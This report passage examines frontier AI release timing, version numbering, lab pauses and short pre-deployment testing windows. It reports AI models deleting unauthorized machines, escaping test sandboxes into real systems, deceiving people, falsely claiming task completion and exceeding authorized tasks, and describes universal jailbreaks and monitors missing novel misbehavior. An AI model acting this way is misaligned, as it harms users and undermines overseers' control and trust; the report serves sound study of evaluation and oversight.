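Labs also make claims about price and performance, which outsiders can check. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Terra was competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the cost, and their ECI scores of 158.9 and 158.7 support the claim of similar performance. Luna, the cheapest tier, scored 156.2, about the same as GPT-5.4. In this case, moving down one tier reduced capability about as much as going back one main version.

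Even the order of version numbers can be confusing. xAI released Grok 4.20 before Grok 4.3 Beta, which makes sense only if 4.20 means the decimal 4.2. In semantic versioning, 4.20 comes after 4.3 because 20 is greater than 3. Grok 4.20 also scored higher than Grok 4.3 Beta, with 152.1 against 149.2, though the intervals overlap.

### Whether small numbers are honest

OpenAI's policy is to let each tier advance at its own pace, so Sol could reach 6.1 while Luna stayed at 6. The policy doesn't explain how large an improvement must be for a model to get a new whole number.

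Anthropic's releases suggest a similar approach. It numbered its first Fable model 5 and released Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 within the next seven weeks. Here too, the numbers can't be used to compare capability across tiers. Sonnet 5 scored 155.9, almost two points below the older Opus 4.8.

One argument for small version increases is that they keep expectations realistic. Many people expected GPT-5 to be as large an advance as GPT-4 and were disappointed. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash brought no measurable gain on the ECI, so a step of 0.1 suited them. Users can also tell from even a small increase that the model has changed, which they couldn't when OpenAI repeatedly updated GPT-4o under the same name.

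Fable 5.2 is another release that suited a small change in version number. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that for most purposes the model would not be noticeably better than Opus 5.5, and recommended it mainly for long or difficult tasks. It was also cheaper than Fable 5.1 and up to 30% faster. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, at maximum effort, Fable 5.1 used about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5 and cost 20% more per task. Customers could not have known from the version numbers that Fable 5.1 would raise their bills and Fable 5.2 would probably lower them.

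A small increase in version number can hide a change in behavior. OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol "a step function better" than GPT-5.5, yet raised the number by only 0.1. Sol's system card reported that it showed misaligned behavior more often than earlier released models in simulated coding work, though the absolute rate was still low. According to Mowshowitz, Sol got around restrictions in a way users would strongly object to in about one in 400 coding tasks.

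In one of the card's examples, a user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, killed active processes and removed working files. A company that tested only whole-number releases carefully would have deployed GPT-5.6 Sol without checking for this behavior, then thoroughly tested GPT-6 Sol, which brought a gain of 1 point.

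## What makes a lab release early or hold back

Labs now train their models in short steps, so they often have a candidate they could launch soon. They can release it or spend more weeks training and testing it. The choice depends on customers, investors and rivals as well as the model.

### What a lab gains either way

A launch brings in customers, who can switch quickly when a better or cheaper model appears. It also attracts attention, particularly if the model tops a ranking. Users' ratings and complaints help the lab train the next version.

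Investors also watch launches. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, ten days before its shares began trading, and priced the model 20% below GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, called the launch critical for the company, whose revenue growth had slowed in the third quarter. The initial public offering (IPO) raised $81 billion and was the largest on record, Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

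Waiting gives a lab time to improve the model, test it more thoroughly and fix dangerous behavior. It also lets the lab find enough computing power to serve customers. Demand for Astra in September was so high that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

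A rival's launch usually makes waiting more expensive. Suppose a lab earns $100 million a week from its current model and would earn $110 million from a new one. Four more weeks of testing would cost it $40 million in lost revenue. If the tests reduce the expected cost of a serious failure by $60 million, the lab should wait. Now suppose a rival releases a strong model, and the lab earns only $85 million a week from its current model but would earn $105 million from the new one. The same four weeks would cost $80 million, so the lab would do better to launch at once, even though the new model's risk hasn't changed.

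The lab may not bear the full cost of a failure either. If other people would bear half of the $60 million and the lab ignored that half, the tests would be worth only $30 million to it, and it would launch early even without a rival.

Competition can occasionally lead a lab to delay a release. A model that would rank second attracts less attention, so the lab may prefer to keep training it until it can take the lead.

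### The code red of December 2025

Within two weeks of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Both generally outperformed GPT-5.1 on benchmarks, according to *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025). Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "code red" and fast-tracked a model codenamed Garlic. GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, 28 days after GPT-5.1.

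The reports give good evidence of OpenAI's motive, but they don't show how much the code red changed the release date. OpenAI declared it in December, at most ten days before launching GPT-5.2. That is far too little time to pretrain a model and leaves little for post-training, so GPT-5.2 must already have been close to finished. The code red may have brought the launch forward by weeks or only by a few days, and it is impossible to tell which without knowing the date OpenAI had planned before Gemini 3 appeared.

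The 28-day gap before GPT-5.2 is weaker evidence of haste than it looks, because it followed an unusually long 98-day wait for GPT-5.1. The two gaps average 63 days, close to OpenAI's usual 65, so by that standard GPT-5.2 was roughly on time after a late GPT-5.1.

GPT-5.2 was a real improvement, regardless of its release schedule. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, OpenAI reported 52.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, compared with 37.6% for Opus 4.5 and 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Opus 4.5 still led by less than a point on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test.

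### Astra's market share and Claude Opus 5.5

In September 2026, Anthropic was under pressure. According to 机器之心's *Astra两周抢走13%份额，Anthropic或提前发新模型* (2026), Astra had about 13% of business spending on AI through OpenRouter just over two weeks after its launch, while Anthropic's Fable models had 8%. OpenRouter gives customers access to many labs' models through one account.

The share of Anthropic's top-tier model, Fable 5, had already stalled at about 11% two months after its release, as many businesses chose the cheaper Opus 5. Of the tokens that OpenRouter customers sent to Anthropic and OpenAI, Anthropic received more than half from January to June, but OpenAI received about 65% in the first week of September. Astra came out on September 3, so part of the shift probably began before its release. OpenRouter's customers can also change models unusually easily, so its figures move faster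 than those of businesses with long contracts.

Reuters then reported that Anthropic was considering an earlier launch of a new model, according to a September 19 article by 机器之心. Three days later, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The timing fits a response to Astra, and Anthropic's approaching IPO gave it a commercial reason to respond.

But Opus 5.5 came 60 days after Opus 5, which is the average gap between Opus releases since Opus 4.5. If Anthropic did bring the release forward, it had originally planned an unusually long gap. Reuters may also have been describing another model, such as Sonnet 5.5, which came out on September 28. The evidence is somewhat stronger for December 2025, when Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had sped up a model, whereas Anthropic was reportedly only considering doing so in September.

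A lab can respond to a rival more quickly by changing its prices. Anthropic charged $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5, and said the model cost about 40% less to use overall than Opus 5. On the same day, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna at about half the launch prices of the previous versions. Astra can't be the only cause of this price competition, because Anthropic had already cut the price of rereading stored text by 75% when it launched Fable 5.1, two days before Astra.

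### The argument for frequent small releases

OpenAI also has a reason for frequent releases that doesn't depend on competition. For years it has argued for iterative deployment, which means releasing AI in small steps rather than developing it privately and then launching a much more powerful system. A lab's own tests can't reveal everything that millions of people will do with a model, so each release exposes failures that the lab missed. If the step is small, the new failures should usually be small too. Employers, lawmakers and the public can also see what AI can do and adapt to it along the way.

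OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* applies similar reasoning to policy and cybersecurity. The company wants governments to set safeguards now and strengthen them with experience. It also argues that AI currently gives defenders a brief advantage over attackers, and that defenders should use this advantage to find and fix weaknesses before powerful attack tools become widely available.

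When OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, public use alerted the company to the problem within days, but the release also exposed users to the model's sycophancy.

Smaller, more frequent releases give people more time to adapt only if they don't speed up overall progress. A lab whose models improve by 12 points a year on some scale can release one model that is 12 points better or six that are each 2 points better. The six releases give the public an earlier view of what is coming. But if they lead every lab to work faster, progress might rise to 18 points a year. Each of the six steps would then be 3 points, and people would have to adapt to more change in the same time.

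In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that a leading company can more easily persuade others to adopt good safety practices, which he calls a "race to the top", but he accepts that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low.

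Releasing models publicly also doesn't reveal failures that happen inside a lab. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment during internal cybersecurity tests. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so experience with the public versions would have been a poor guide to how they would behave in the tests.

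The argument about defenders supports early access for selected organizations more than a general release, which reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. Anthropic already restricts Mythos to approved organizations. Iterative deployment is therefore a good reason not to save up improvements for one large launch, but a weak reason to make progress faster.

### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

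Safety concerns affected OpenAI's schedule several times in 2026. In August, the company said it could not rule out that its Astra model had "critical" cybersecurity capabilities, the highest level in its risk rules. Constantin reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) that the company paused some work and slowed the model's development. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, OpenAI cited both the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face incident.

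Astra came out on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI released it 56 days after GPT-5.6, nine days less than its average gap between flagships. The slowdown may still have delayed Astra if OpenAI had planned to release it even sooner.

A second incident led to a more complete halt. On September 20, an agent in a closed training environment found a gap in the network filtering and contacted a public chatbot service. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company stopped training and evaluating its newest models, and stopped running them with tools. It abandoned the affected training run and planned to start a new one with stronger measures against such behavior.

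OpenAI announced the pause on September 25. It said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The pause ended on October 1.

ChatGPT and the API kept running during the pause, and OpenAI continued to launch models it had already trained. It released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22 and GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29, so someone judging its pace by releases would have thought it was speeding up.

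On September 28, the day before GPT-6.1 Sol came out, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, Otago Daily Times, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more often and did not reliably stay within the tasks they had authorized.

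This decision lengthened the wait for the next Astra model. An October launch would have come 28 to 58 days after Astra, but customers waited 64 to 88 days for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the Astra tier has no version 6.1 as a result. OpenAI still had a competitive product to sell in the meantime, the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, and a lab with several tiers can hold one model back more easily than a lab with only one.

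OpenAI has since added checks at earlier stages. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, says that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company hopes to develop these documents into safety cases, detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release, and OpenAI now reviews a model before it moves from one stage to the next. A lab that finds a problem during training can fix it before customers expect the model, when a delay is less disruptive.

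### Calls to slow down, and the launches that followed

Amodei called for slower progress on September 12, nine days after Astra's launch. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because labs were using it to build the next models. The Hugging Face incident had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents, behaving equally badly, could cause catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over large numbers of computers across the internet.

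He proposed three steps:

- outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees
- common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries
- an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments

Anthropic committed only to the first step on its own. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination between companies face legal obstacles and would need government support.

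Anthropic then released models more often than usual. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the essay, followed by Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2. These four main releases came within 58 days of the essay, about one every two weeks, compared with an average of one every 29 days since Opus 4.5. 机器之心 suggested that Anthropic might accept a slowdown only while it was ahead.

In Anthropic's defense, Amodei had said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He wanted capabilities to improve more slowly, and a lab can release a cheaper or smaller model without advancing the frontier. This justifies the release of Haiku 5.5 better than the releases of the larger models. Opus 5.5 scored about 3 points higher than Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October, and Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index in November. Some of the work on these models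 must have come before the essay, so the launches are better evidence of how willing Anthropic was to hold back finished models than of how fast it worked afterward.

Any lab that slows down alone risks losing customers to those that don't. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI later made a similar argument for shared safety checks and said its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). At a staff meeting in September, Altman had also raised the idea of a coordinated pause.

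Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should be trusted to regulate itself while companies compete for market share and investors' money. He notes that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing its IPO. Government action was also uncertain, as President Donald Trump said later that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because he wanted to keep the country's lead over China.

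### What Anthropic slowed in November

On November 30, Amodei announced several measures that Anthropic had taken without waiting for its rivals. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of its model weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities and efficiency work to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

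Under the fourth measure, which Amodei called an experiment, Anthropic's researchers will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. This is meant to slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next.

The measures adopted by the two companies affect different parts of the work.

| Measure | What it stops or delays | What can continue |
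|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause, September 20 to October 1 | Training and testing of its newest models | Sales and launches of finished models |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | One public release | Other releases and research |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | The next large training run | Sales of current models and smaller-scale research |
| Anthropic's pause on general release | Public access to new frontier models | Research and internal use |
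| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model in capabilities research | Research with earlier models |

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Critics thought the 14-day wait was far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that if Anthropic needs six more generations of Claude to reach extremely powerful AI, waiting 14 days for each would add only 84 days. Amodei proposes that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

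Investors did not seem to mind when Anthropic paused the release of its next model. Its shares rose on the news despite growing criticism of the company from AI safety advocates (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026), and were up about 8% in early trading (Parekh, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, 2026). This is weak evidence about how investors would react to a delay that lost the company customers, because Anthropic's existing products stayed on sale and a share price can rise for several reasons at once.

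### Why research can continue when releases slow

A public release comes near the end of a lab's work on a model. If the lab postpones the release, researchers can still use the model to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for the next model. The lab may have more computing power for research, because it doesn't have to serve the new model to millions of customers. A long delay would eventually cost the lab revenue that it could have spent on more computers, but a delay of a few weeks need not slow research.

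Delaying pretraining affects research more directly, though Anthropic's six-week delay probably has little effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The estimate is small because Anthropic can keep improving its training methods and existing models during the six weeks, then apply what it has learned to the postponed run.

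Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if it applies to every frontier model during the period when AI takes over AI research. In the group's projection, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are medians of wide ranges.

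Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. Each delay is more than twice as long as the wait, probably because the wait applies to one AI model after another. The delays are still no more than a few months because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Both estimates rely on the same model of AI progress, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

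Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown, and to resume, slowly, only if the talks fail. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Pausing only public releases mainly widens the gap between the models a lab has and those its customers can use. The lab's score on a public ranking stays flat during the pause, even if its research continues at the same speed.

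## How much testing a model gets before launch

A lab can hold back a dangerous model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, only if its tests find the danger in time. In most documented cases since late 2024, outside testers first got access to a model one to four weeks before its release, and they often had a week or less for the tests themselves.

### From checkpoint to system card

Once a lab has a candidate checkpoint, it runs automated evaluations. Many use fixed questions, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also describes one that uses recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. GPT-5.5 wrote a new final reply to each conversation, and software labeled replies that might break OpenAI's rules. Once built, tests like this need few people to run, and a lab can speed them up by using more computers.

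Tests for dangerous capabilities take longer to prepare because human experts have to write them. For one biology test, scientists with PhDs wrote up 52 laboratory procedures they had used and added three questions about mistakes in each. Another 12 experts then answered the questions so OpenAI could compare the model with people. A lab can reuse such a test on every later version, but some tests still take days to run. In one OpenAI test, GPT-5.5 searched for exploitable flaws in widely used software for several days at a time.

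Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, then try to get past the safeguards. They especially look for a universal jailbreak, one method that works on many forbidden requests. Skilled people have to study each refusal and try another approach, though software can do part of the work. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, introduced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks.

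Outside groups test models alongside the lab's own staff. For GPT-5.5, they included AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The nonprofit SecureBio tested the model's knowledge of biology, the security company Irregular tested its hacking skills, and Apollo Research looked for deception. OpenAI also gave the two government bodies a version that refused fewer requests, so they could measure abilities that refusals might hide in the public version.

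Some outside experts check a lab's methods instead of testing the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the example of gpt-oss, an open-weight model. To see what a malicious user could achieve with it, OpenAI trained it to be as dangerous as possible. Few outside groups have the equipment to repeat that experiment, so the experts spent several weeks reviewing OpenAI's procedure and results. OpenAI changed the procedure in response.

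The lab then fixes the problems testers found. Adjusting a classifier is usually faster than retraining the model, and retraining can also disrupt behavior that had already passed testing. Either way, testers should try the corrected version, and they can't start until it is ready. Fixing and retesting therefore take time even if every automated test is instant.

Finally, the lab publishes the system card, which may still be incomplete at launch. OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 card a day after release to add information about API safeguards. Six days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected the stated token limit for one test.

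### Documented testing windows

Most of the periods below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's compilation of statements in system cards and testers' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. METR and SecureBio give the dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.5 in their reports, and the last row comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

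| Model and release | Tester | First access before release | Time spent testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Experts recruited by OpenAI | Recruitment began about 7 months before | Six months, according to the Financial Times |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months | Continued after launch |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | About a week |
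| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Not stated | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 28 days | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | 7 days | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 15 days | 10 days to a first draft |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | At least 11 days | 8 days |
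| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | Not stated | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days | Less than 12 days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 21 days | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | AISI | None | None before release |

The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since three working weeks contain 15 working days. Testing also has to end early enough for the developer to fix any problems it reveals. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before its launch and shared preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before OpenAI released it. SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 ended two weeks before launch, which gave OpenAI more time to respond.

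There are few figures on testing time for models from later in 2026. METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, the day OpenAI previewed the model. The report lists what METR had access to, but not for how long. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it published a report on Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, the day the model was released. METR therefore began work before the public could use either model, but the dates don't show how long it had to test them.

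### Whether the windows are shrinking

Concern about shorter testing grew in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to test o3. Testing of GPT-4 had taken six months, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one tester called the change "reckless".

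Other testers had longer with o3, including METR, which had three weeks. The comparison with GPT-4 is also harsh, because GPT-4 was a new generation with little earlier testing to build on. By the time of o3, OpenAI could reuse existing tests, contacts and procedures.

Comparing the time one tester spent on different models is fairer. METR spent six days on o1-preview and seven on GPT-4.5, then about three weeks each on o3 and GPT-5. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it took ten days from first access to a draft report. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew for about a year before it fell, possibly because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a smaller step than GPT-5.

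AISI had about a week to test Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, eight days for Opus 4.5 and three working days for Opus 4.6. It had no access to Mythos 5.1 before release. CAISI had a one-week window for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. These records suggest that AISI's testing time with Anthropic's models declined, but they are too few and too inconsistent to establish an industry-wide trend.

There is better evidence that testing time does not depend on how much a model has improved. Opus 4.6 made an unusually large gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, yet AISI had fewer days to test it than it had for Opus 4.5. A lab can't know the final index score when it plans the tests, but its own benchmarks should show whether a candidate model is unusually strong.

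Most of these periods are also shorter than outside standards recommend. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. METR first had access to GPT-5 20 business days before release, but actively evaluated it for only three weeks.

Testers would struggle to spend four weeks on every model. At that rate, the 35 main releases between January 1 and December 5, 2026, would have required 140 weeks of testing. A testing organization would have needed about three teams working continuously, with no time for retests or building new evaluations.

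METR lists six evaluation reports produced with developers in 2025 but only two in 2026 through late September. The list understates METR's work, because METR has moved some of its effort from single models to whole companies and, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, also tested Claude Mythos 5.

Testers also have to secure their own systems. AISI changed its security arrangements in 2026 after AI agents in a cyber evaluation took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Safer test environments take time to build, and AISI said in October that some of that work was unfinished.

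### GPT-5.5's unverified safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on April 23, 2026, although testers could not check a fix and the model was unusually good at computer attacks. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of AISI's expert-level tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4, though the margins of error overlap. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours.

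To keep these skills from attackers, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and used a fast classifier to pass conversations about cybersecurity to another model, which could block a reply. OpenAI could also restrict or ban suspicious accounts. Security professionals who passed its checks could apply for a version with fewer restrictions.

AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. But the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked, and OpenAI launched the model without that check.

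OpenAI had also run separate campaigns with outside red-teamers, and it reported that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak they had found. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the known attacks, but it is much less informative about how long a skilled attacker would need to find a new one. AISI had measured that time at about six hours for the earlier safeguards, and repeating its test would have shown whether it had changed.

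Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5 was safe to release. Its author, Shakeel Hashim, accepted that the updated safeguards might work and that account monitoring gave extra protection. He objected to a private company alone making the final decision when a failure could affect national security. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview, which had similar hacking skills, to a small group of users, so far fewer people could have used a jailbreak.

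The immediate cause was a configuration error, which a longer testing window would not have prevented. But a short delay could probably have given AISI time to test a corrected version, since the original attack took only six hours to develop. Even if OpenAI had waited another week, the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 would have been shorter than usual for its flagship models.

### What a short test can miss

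Testers who start early often receive a model that the lab is still changing. METR, for example, received an early checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4, 2025, and a newer one on November 7. OpenAI confirmed on November 11 that the newer checkpoint was final. The next day, it told METR that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests.

METR sent OpenAI a draft report on November 14. METR's main published results all came from tests after the bug warning, so it had two days to collect results before sending the draft and a week before the model's release. It found no signs that the model was deliberately performing badly, but it had readable reasoning from only 81 runs and called its evidence weak.

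A later checkpoint can be considerably more capable. After AISI published its pre-release tests of Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint that performed better and became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. OpenAI has defended early testing on the grounds that such checkpoints are nearly identical to the final models. The Mythos Preview results show that this isn't always true, but it was a reasonable description of GPT-5.5. The two GPT-5.5 checkpoints SecureBio tested differed only slightly from the released model, and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the final version.

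Limiting the number of tokens a model can use in a test can also make it look weaker than it is. In the GPT-5.5 tests, AISI allowed 50 million tokens for each attempt at an individual task and 100 million for each simulated network. Performance was still improving at both limits, so OpenAI described its results as a lower bound on what the model could do.

Rare successes are particularly easy to miss. If all attempts are independent:

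chance of seeing at least one success = 1 − (1 − success rate)^(number of attempts)

Suppose a model completes an attack in 10% of attempts. A tester who makes three attempts has a 27% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, compared with 65% for ten attempts and 96% for thirty. A tester with three days may have to choose between trying one task many times and covering more tasks, while an attacker interested in one target can concentrate on it.

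Human testing is limited too. Three of SecureBio's experts spent a combined 22 hours or so talking to the GPT-5.5 checkpoints. They found that the models generally refused high-risk requests, but harmless-sounding explanations could sometimes weaken the refusals. The experts did not systematically try to jailbreak the safeguards and could not say whether a determined user would get past them.

Testers sometimes have too little time to reach a conclusion. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and another checkpoint two days later. It expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card.

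In its earlier system card for Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic acknowledged that outside testers had worked at "fairly short notice" and with "very rapid turnaround". Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, argued that a few days of testing were not enough and that the problem was getting worse because even Anthropic now released models a month or two apart. He thought he would probably have approved the release of Opus 4.6 after proper testing, but he wasn't certain.

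### Replies to the criticism

Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, defended the shorter tests of 2025 by pointing to automation and said OpenAI had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automated tests have since become more realistic. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 as a coding agent by replaying its employees' earlier coding sessions, using a simulator to imitate the responses of outside tools. Another model asked to identify the original session succeeded only 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing.

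OpenAI's automated monitor worked well on familiar kinds of misbehavior but less well on new ones. The monitor rates misbehavior from 0 to 4, and people mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. To simulate an unfamiliar kind, OpenAI removed the description of a known kind from the monitor's instructions. Fewer than half of the cases previously rated 3 kept that rating, so most would have missed the main human review, although 95% still received at least a 2. OpenAI was developing further checks to catch unusual cases with lower ratings.

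Using models to test models can save a great deal of human work without replacing it. METR used a GPT-5-based monitor to check 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and METR's staff judged 14 of those to be real cheating. Mowshowitz worries about labs relying on models much more heavily than this, because most of the results in the Opus 4.6 system card came from Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision.

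Automation also saves less time than it might seem to. Suppose a lab needs three days for automated tests, seven for expert attacks, four for fixes and three for retesting, one after another. If it cuts the automated tests to three hours, the total falls from 17 days to just over 14. Starting the expert attacks earlier would save more time, but the experts would then be more likely to test a checkpoint that later changes.

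Evaluators can learn more in the available time when they have deeper access to a model. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, as saying that more access and better methods had made the evaluation of GPT-5 more meaningful than those of earlier models. METR could read the model's reasoning, which helped it judge whether GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming. OpenAI also answered a checklist about training and known capabilities that METR could not investigate from outside, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

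Testers with more access get better evidence, but they often depend more on the lab that supplies it. METR used a similar checklist for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but did not verify OpenAI's answers. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed the conclusions, but warned the public against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

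Labs can also reuse evidence from earlier models. Anthropic noted in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. If a weaker model shows no new dangerous behavior, a lab can reasonably spend less time testing for dangers it has already ruled out in a stronger one.

An assessment can cover future models too. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it estimated how much OpenAI's models might improve over the next six months if past trends continued. Even a high estimate was below the level that METR considered dangerous for the risks it studied. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 during those six months, and METR lists no separate evaluation report for any of them. METR warned that its forecast would not hold if OpenAI made a breakthrough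 or suddenly used much more compute.

Relying on an older model's test results works better for general capability than for behavior. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing an impossible programming task in 29% of runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. A tester who relied on the GPT-5.4 results would have missed this fourfold increase. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 also rates its alignment risk as higher than that of earlier Sonnets, though still very low.

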